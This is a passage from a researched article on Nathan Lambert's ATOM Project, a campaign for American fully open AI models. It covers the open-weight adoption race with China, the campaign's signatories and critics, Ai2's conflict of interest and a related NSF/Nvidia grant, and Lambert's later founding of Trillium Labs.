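The campaign also changed the main recommendation from "at least one lab" to "multiple labs", matching the memo's original call for several clusters and centres. It lowered the minimum size for a leading model from 200 billion parameters to 100 billion. It gave no reason for this, but the change brought the larger gpt-oss model into range. It also added "We estimate" before the claim that 10,000 GPUs were the entry point, a fair correction because Lambert had never derived that number.

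### Where the two countries' models stood in late 2026

Lambert predicted that the gap in adoption would grow, and it did. By 27 March 2026 the campaign had counted 942 million downloads for Qwen, about three times the total for all the Chinese models it had counted in August 2025. Meta was second with 476 million, but its downloads had almost stopped growing, and its share of the tokens in the OpenRouter data had dropped from 37% in January 2025 to nothing by that August. The newer American developers had grown from a low base since August 2025, with Nvidia gaining 31 million downloads, Ai2 15 million and IBM 9 million.

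America's position was weaker among the largest models, the class Lambert most wanted it to enter. In May 2026 only two of the ten most-downloaded models above 250 billion parameters were American, and both were versions of Llama 3.1, from July 2024. American companies had begun to release new models of this size, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. But according to 腾讯科技, most American models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many were conversions that made a model run better on particular chips.

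The memo's deadline of 6 to 12 months expired in August 2026. America seems to have missed it, because a timeline of key open-weight models that Lambert showed at Harvard that October lists only Chinese models after gpt-oss: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and three models from Zhipu's GLM series.

Amazon came close four months after the deadline with Ergo, which uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Lambert put Ergo at about 38 on the fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index, between GLM 5.3 (perhaps the low 30s) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (the low 40s). Amazon's own comparison (2026) gives a similar order. Ergo beat every other American open-weight model on all seven coding tests, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on eight of the nine public tests in the full table, which also cover science and office work. Ergo's clearest wins over Kimi were on tasks from Amazon's businesses.

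The gap between these two models and the closed ones depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, Kimi solved 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, while Anthropic's closed Fable 5.2 solved 75.2%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a harder set of scientific tasks, Kimi solved 35.7%, Ergo 21.3% and Fable 70.2%. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which fits the memo's size range, solved only 3.7% of the DeepSWE tasks.

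Lambert thought Amazon and Nvidia were both giving models away because they sell chips, and cheap models increase demand for chips. In 2025 he had hoped that private companies, philanthropists and government agencies would pay for open models together, but by late 2026 much of the money was coming from companies that sell hardware. Their motive may last longer than Meta's enthusiasm did, but it gives them no reason to publish their training data.

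The Republican chairmen of two House committees reached conclusions much like the memo's after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, and published the results on 20 November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance that customers want. The chairmen compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. In the memo, Lambert had similarly compared free Chinese models to China's practice of selling subsidised exports below cost.

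The investigators also found evidence of use that download counts miss. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures would not reveal this use either. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from only these two companies and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so their evidence shows how deeply a business can come to rely on these models but not how common such reliance is.

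The chairmen, like Lambert, called for a national effort to build American open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Eleven days later, Ergo weakened their finding about price and performance. It solved more of Amazon's own software tasks than Kimi K3.1 Pro and cost less, at $1.41 per task against $1.58.

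Licences no longer clearly favour China either. Lambert had written in the memo that simple terms helped Chinese models spread. By October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot required a separate agreement from hosting companies that earned more than $20 million, and its Chinese rival MiniMax had a similar threshold. Google had by then moved its Gemma models to Apache 2.0. Amazon, however, set revenue-sharing terms for Ergo.

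## How the campaign was launched, and Ai2's part in it

Lambert launched the ATOM Project on 4 August 2025 with a website, a post in Interconnects, a thread on X and a five-minute YouTube video. The post contained the whole memo, but he urged readers to visit the website, which had charts and a form for signing in support. In a later Interconnects post, *What I've been building*, he called the memo "arguably a manifesto".

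### From American DeepSeek to ATOM

Lambert told Interconnects readers that he was turning American DeepSeek into "a more lasting brand", and an idea into "a coalition with real impact". The old name made sense only while DeepSeek was the sole leading Chinese rival. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that the memo was prompted by a wave of capable models from many Chinese organisations that summer.

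"Truly open" in the new name suggests a full release, but Lambert had just relaxed that requirement in the new memo. He returned to the stricter meaning later in August, in an email interview with The New Stack, a technology news site. He said that "not all 'open' models are created equally" and that he wanted people to respect the decision to release models fully. The librarian Gary Price reproduced parts of the interview on his own site (Price, 2025, *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*).

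ATOM was a call for signatures and resources, and its website asked visitors to consider what they could contribute. Although Lambert had said he was not starting an organisation, the Washington Post reported that the campaign aimed "to create a U.S.-based AI lab". The confusion is understandable, because the memo recommended that America maintain such a lab. It did not say who should run the lab, so a company willing to pay for 10,000 GPUs would still have had to find someone to use them.

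Lambert told the Post that much of the problem was coordination. According to the article quoted on Slashdot, he thought earlier open projects such as BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia had been willing to take more legal risk for the sake of science but had too little money. Signatures can show a potential funder that others are interested, though they cannot buy chips. Lambert described this effect more generally when he left Ai2: "When you convince people it's going to happen it only becomes more likely."

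Lambert was selective about whom he tried to convince. He had introduced ATOM as a "community movement", but he told The New Stack that the strategy "was never to seek broad public support". He had targeted key people in machine learning and had also spoken to policymakers in Washington. This was a change from July, when he had picked a name for its broad appeal. The narrower approach was realistic, since very few people control enough chips to train a model of the size he wanted.

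Lambert seems to have been the memo's main author. The memo uses "we" throughout, but Lambert and Florian Brand, who wrote the 2026 report together, cite the project under Lambert's name alone. Brand was already working with him in August 2025, when they published a ranking of Chinese developers that appears in Interconnects' *open source* archive. In their report, they also thank Caithrin Rintoul for "invaluable support for this project", which may refer only to the report.

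Preparation began around the time of the July proposal. Hugging Face, whose chief executive signed the campaign, supplied much of its evidence by providing download histories up to 10 July. The company was the only source of these older figures because they covered downloads from its own site. In early July, Lambert's side started its own program to record every public model's download count each day, so the later counts do not depend on Hugging Face's cooperation in the same way.

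### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The Post reported that "more than a dozen" industry figures had signed, and named six of them. A December 2025 copy of the ATOM Project's website, *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, lists 15 "notable signatories". The table shows the six from the Post and five others whose organisations or careers are relevant to the campaign.

| Signatory | Position | Named by the Post at launch | On the December 2025 list |
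|---|---|---|---|
| Clement Delangue | Chief executive, Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Oleksii Kuchaiev | Director of applied research, Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Bill Gurley | General partner, Benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Christopher Manning | Professor, Stanford | Yes | Yes |
| Dylan Patel | Chief executive, SemiAnalysis | Yes | Yes |
| Percy Liang | Professor, Stanford | No | Yes |
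| Sergey Levine | Professor, Berkeley | No | Yes |
| Miles Brundage | Former head of policy research, OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Vincent Weisser | Chief executive, Prime Intellect | No | Yes |
| Ali Farhadi | Chief executive, Ai2 | No | Yes |

The Post named only some of the supporters, so the five people missing from its article may still have signed by launch day. Kwon's absence in December does not show that he withdrew, because the campaign chose which names to call notable. In mid-August, Lambert was still mentioning "OpenAI C-suite executives" as surprising signatories.

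Nvidia had the most obvious commercial interest, since even the smallest cluster in the memo would have meant an order of about $400 million for the kind of chips it sells. Hugging Face distributes open models, so more good ones would bring it more users. Gurley is a venture capitalist, and open models could give startups an alternative to paying a closed lab for every request.

OpenAI's interest is harder to work out, because a strong free model could take customers from its paid ones. But the company was a day away from releasing gpt-oss, and its plans were already known. TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), a summary of Lambert's interview of 9 July, mentions the coming model and includes a prediction of a permissive licence such as Apache or MIT. By signing, Kwon supported a cause his employer was about to contribute to. A few days later, Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows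 how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) described the release much as the campaign would have, as part of an American attempt to catch up with China.

The academics wanted models they could study, but some also built models. Liang leads Marin, a Stanford project that trains fully open models. Manning invests in AI companies, and Levine co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Levine's signature must have pleased Lambert, who had asked Levine to supervise him when he arrived at Berkeley in 2017 and been turned down. Brundage had no obvious commercial stake, and he brought a policy background that most of the other signatories lacked.

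Six of the 15 people on the December list (Delangue, Kuchaiev, Weisser, Farhadi, Liang and Manning) worked for organisations that the same website named as American developers of open models. They knew the subject well and could act on the memo's advice. They were also among the most likely recipients of any money it raised, so their signatures are evidence that the field wanted more support, but weaker evidence that the country needed to provide it.

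### Press coverage and critics

The Washington Post gave the campaign its widest early coverage on 6 August. It supported Lambert's account of America's position with an Artificial Analysis ranking in which only five of the top 15 models were open, all five of them Chinese. The New Stack's interview followed later that month. It's FOSS, a site for users of open-source software, described ATOM as an attempt to "undo the damage" to America's open AI ecosystem. WIRED covered the campaign in November.

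The most direct attack on the campaign's national purpose came from China's Global Times, which published an editorial on 7 August on why American efforts were "failing to halt" Chinese AI. Thinktank.pk's *Fact checking China's bold claims against US ATOM plan* (2025) notes that the newspaper belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main paper. The editorial writers suspected that ATOM was "tinged with the intention" of containing competitors. They argued that open source depends on inclusiveness and long-term collaboration, and that America would fail if it used open models to hold China back.

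Containment is an odd charge against open models, because Chinese companies could download an American model as easily as American companies download Qwen, and they could also learn from a truly open release how to train one. If Lambert had wanted to keep technology from China, he would have asked for closed models. He wanted American developers to get the benefits of openness, such as the attention of researchers and what the memo calls "soft power".

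The editorial writers had some grounds for their suspicion. Lambert had compared China's free models to subsidised exports, and had ended the memo by calling open models "the foundation of AI supremacy". Both passages were still on the website in December, after the campaign had revised other parts of the text. Lambert had also argued that America was losing to a country that made deliberate, concentrated investments. The editorial gave this argument some support, since its writers said that China's government sets the overall direction for open-source AI and backs it with policy.

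The head of OpenAgents had already objected to the word "American" in July. Lambert evidently disagreed, since he kept the word when he chose the new name. His reasons for distrusting Chinese developers do not explain why a French or Canadian model would not be enough. His argument that a country benefits from hosting research gives Americans a better reason to want an American model, but gives people elsewhere little reason to want one.

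Slashdot readers raised more practical doubts. One objected to spending any taxpayers' money on AI and wanted companies to use their shareholders' money instead. The objection has some force, because the memo lists government agencies among its possible funders and Lambert never compared open models with other uses of public money. In July, according to TBPN Digest, he had defended public spending on computing power as cheap insurance against Chinese dominance, at a fraction of what the large companies spend on closed models. But he had not estimated the loss it would prevent, so he had not shown that the insurance was worth buying.

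Another reader doubted that people who want the best AI care whether it is open. Someone replied that customers of a closed model never know how long they will have access to it, citing the complaints that week about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. That is a good argument for open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the public should also pay for releasing training data, which most customers would never use.

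### Was ATOM an Ai2 project?

Lambert launched ATOM in a personal capacity, as the Post reported, and later evidence fits this. In his farewell post in Interconnects, he recalled "weekend cram sessions for ATOM" and listed them with his newsletter and his book, apart from his main work on Olmo. When he and Brand published their report in April 2026, he still worked at Ai2, but they gave their affiliation as Interconnects AI. Nothing suggests that the institute commissioned the memo or paid for the campaign.

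Still, the campaign owed a good deal to Ai2. Lambert had learned there what it takes to train and release an open model, and in July he had written in Interconnects, "I want to do this at Ai2." Ai2's chief executive signed the memo. Outsiders also associated the campaign with Ai2. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Ai2 and fully Open AI models* described the institute's models and then introduced ATOM as the work of one of its leading researchers.

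This created a conflict of interest. Ai2 was the best-known American developer of fully open models, so if a funder had accepted Lambert's argument, his employer would have been one of the first candidates for the money. GeekWire describes Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, as a research-focused nonprofit, so Lambert did not stand to get rich as a founder or shareholder might. But the funding would have given him more computing power for his research and a better chance of building the model he had proposed.

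Lambert had been frank about this interest in July, but it was harder to see in August because the memo does not mention Ai2. The omission kept the campaign separate from his employer and left room for other laboratories to take up the idea. But it also meant that a memo arguing that America lacked fully open models left out the main American example. Lambert could have said that Olmo was too small to count, which was true, and disclosed there that he worked at Ai2.

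The conflict of interest was clearest in the campaign's list of American developers, published on its website three days after Ai2 released Olmo 3. The campaign called the largest Olmo 3 model the "best fully open LM ever made" and put Ai2 among the four developers it was watching most closely. The praise was reasonable, since Olmo 3 had few fully open rivals, but Lambert had helped lead the model's post-training and was in effect reviewing his own work.

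Lambert's conflict of interest does not make the memo's evidence wrong, because anyone could check the Hugging Face downloads and public rankings, and people with no connection to Ai2 reached similar conclusions from them. The conflict matters more for the remedy, which rested on his own judgement. He may have been right that expanding existing teams was better than building a new government laboratory, but this approach also favoured institutes like Ai2.

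### The award of August 2025

On 14 August 2025, ten days after the launch, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open AI models for scientific research. The foundation was to provide $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project, called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, looked a lot like what Lambert had been asking for, because a public agency and a chip company were paying an existing nonprofit to make fully open models.

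There is no evidence that ATOM influenced the foundation's decision, although the timing might suggest it did. The foundation reviews proposals for large projects over many months, so Ai2 must have applied well before Lambert published the memo, and probably before he proposed the American DeepSeek Project.

The award is relevant to the conflict of interest because Lambert's employer, Ai2, was about to benefit from the kind of funding he recommended. In his July interview, he had named Nvidia as one of the companies with the strongest reasons to pay for American open models, and Ai2's application was probably under review at the time. He had good grounds for his general argument, and he may not have known the status of the application.

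The $152 million was within Lambert's July estimate for one large model and was a large grant for academic science, but it was far too little for the laboratory he had described in the memo. At $2 an hour per chip, it would rent 10,000 H100s for a little over ten months, with nothing left for salaries, and Ai2 had to make it last several years.

### After Ai2

Neither Lambert nor Farhadi is still at Ai2. Lambert left at the start of June 2026. He wrote that after Olmo 3 it had been "clear that some changes were coming" and that he had never started another big post-training project. He had nearly joined one of the large companies while looking for his next job, and he did not blame researchers who did join them. He thought the United States was failing to support scientists who wanted to work in public, and he expected China to become the global home of AI research within a few years.

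Lambert's plans had become more modest since the previous summer and did not require a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. He was now most excited by medium-sized open models trained for specific tasks, which could work alongside the best closed models and beat them on price. He also wanted to improve fully open recipes for post-training, which he thought were about as far behind the industry as they had ever been, but he was not sure he would manage it that year.

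For a while he kept the details to himself. His profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, *Nathan Lambert*, calls him the founder of "a stealth AI lab". In October 2026, fourteen months after saying that ATOM did not involve starting an organisation, he launched Trillium Labs, which Hugging Face's *Trillium Labs* page lists as a nonprofit.
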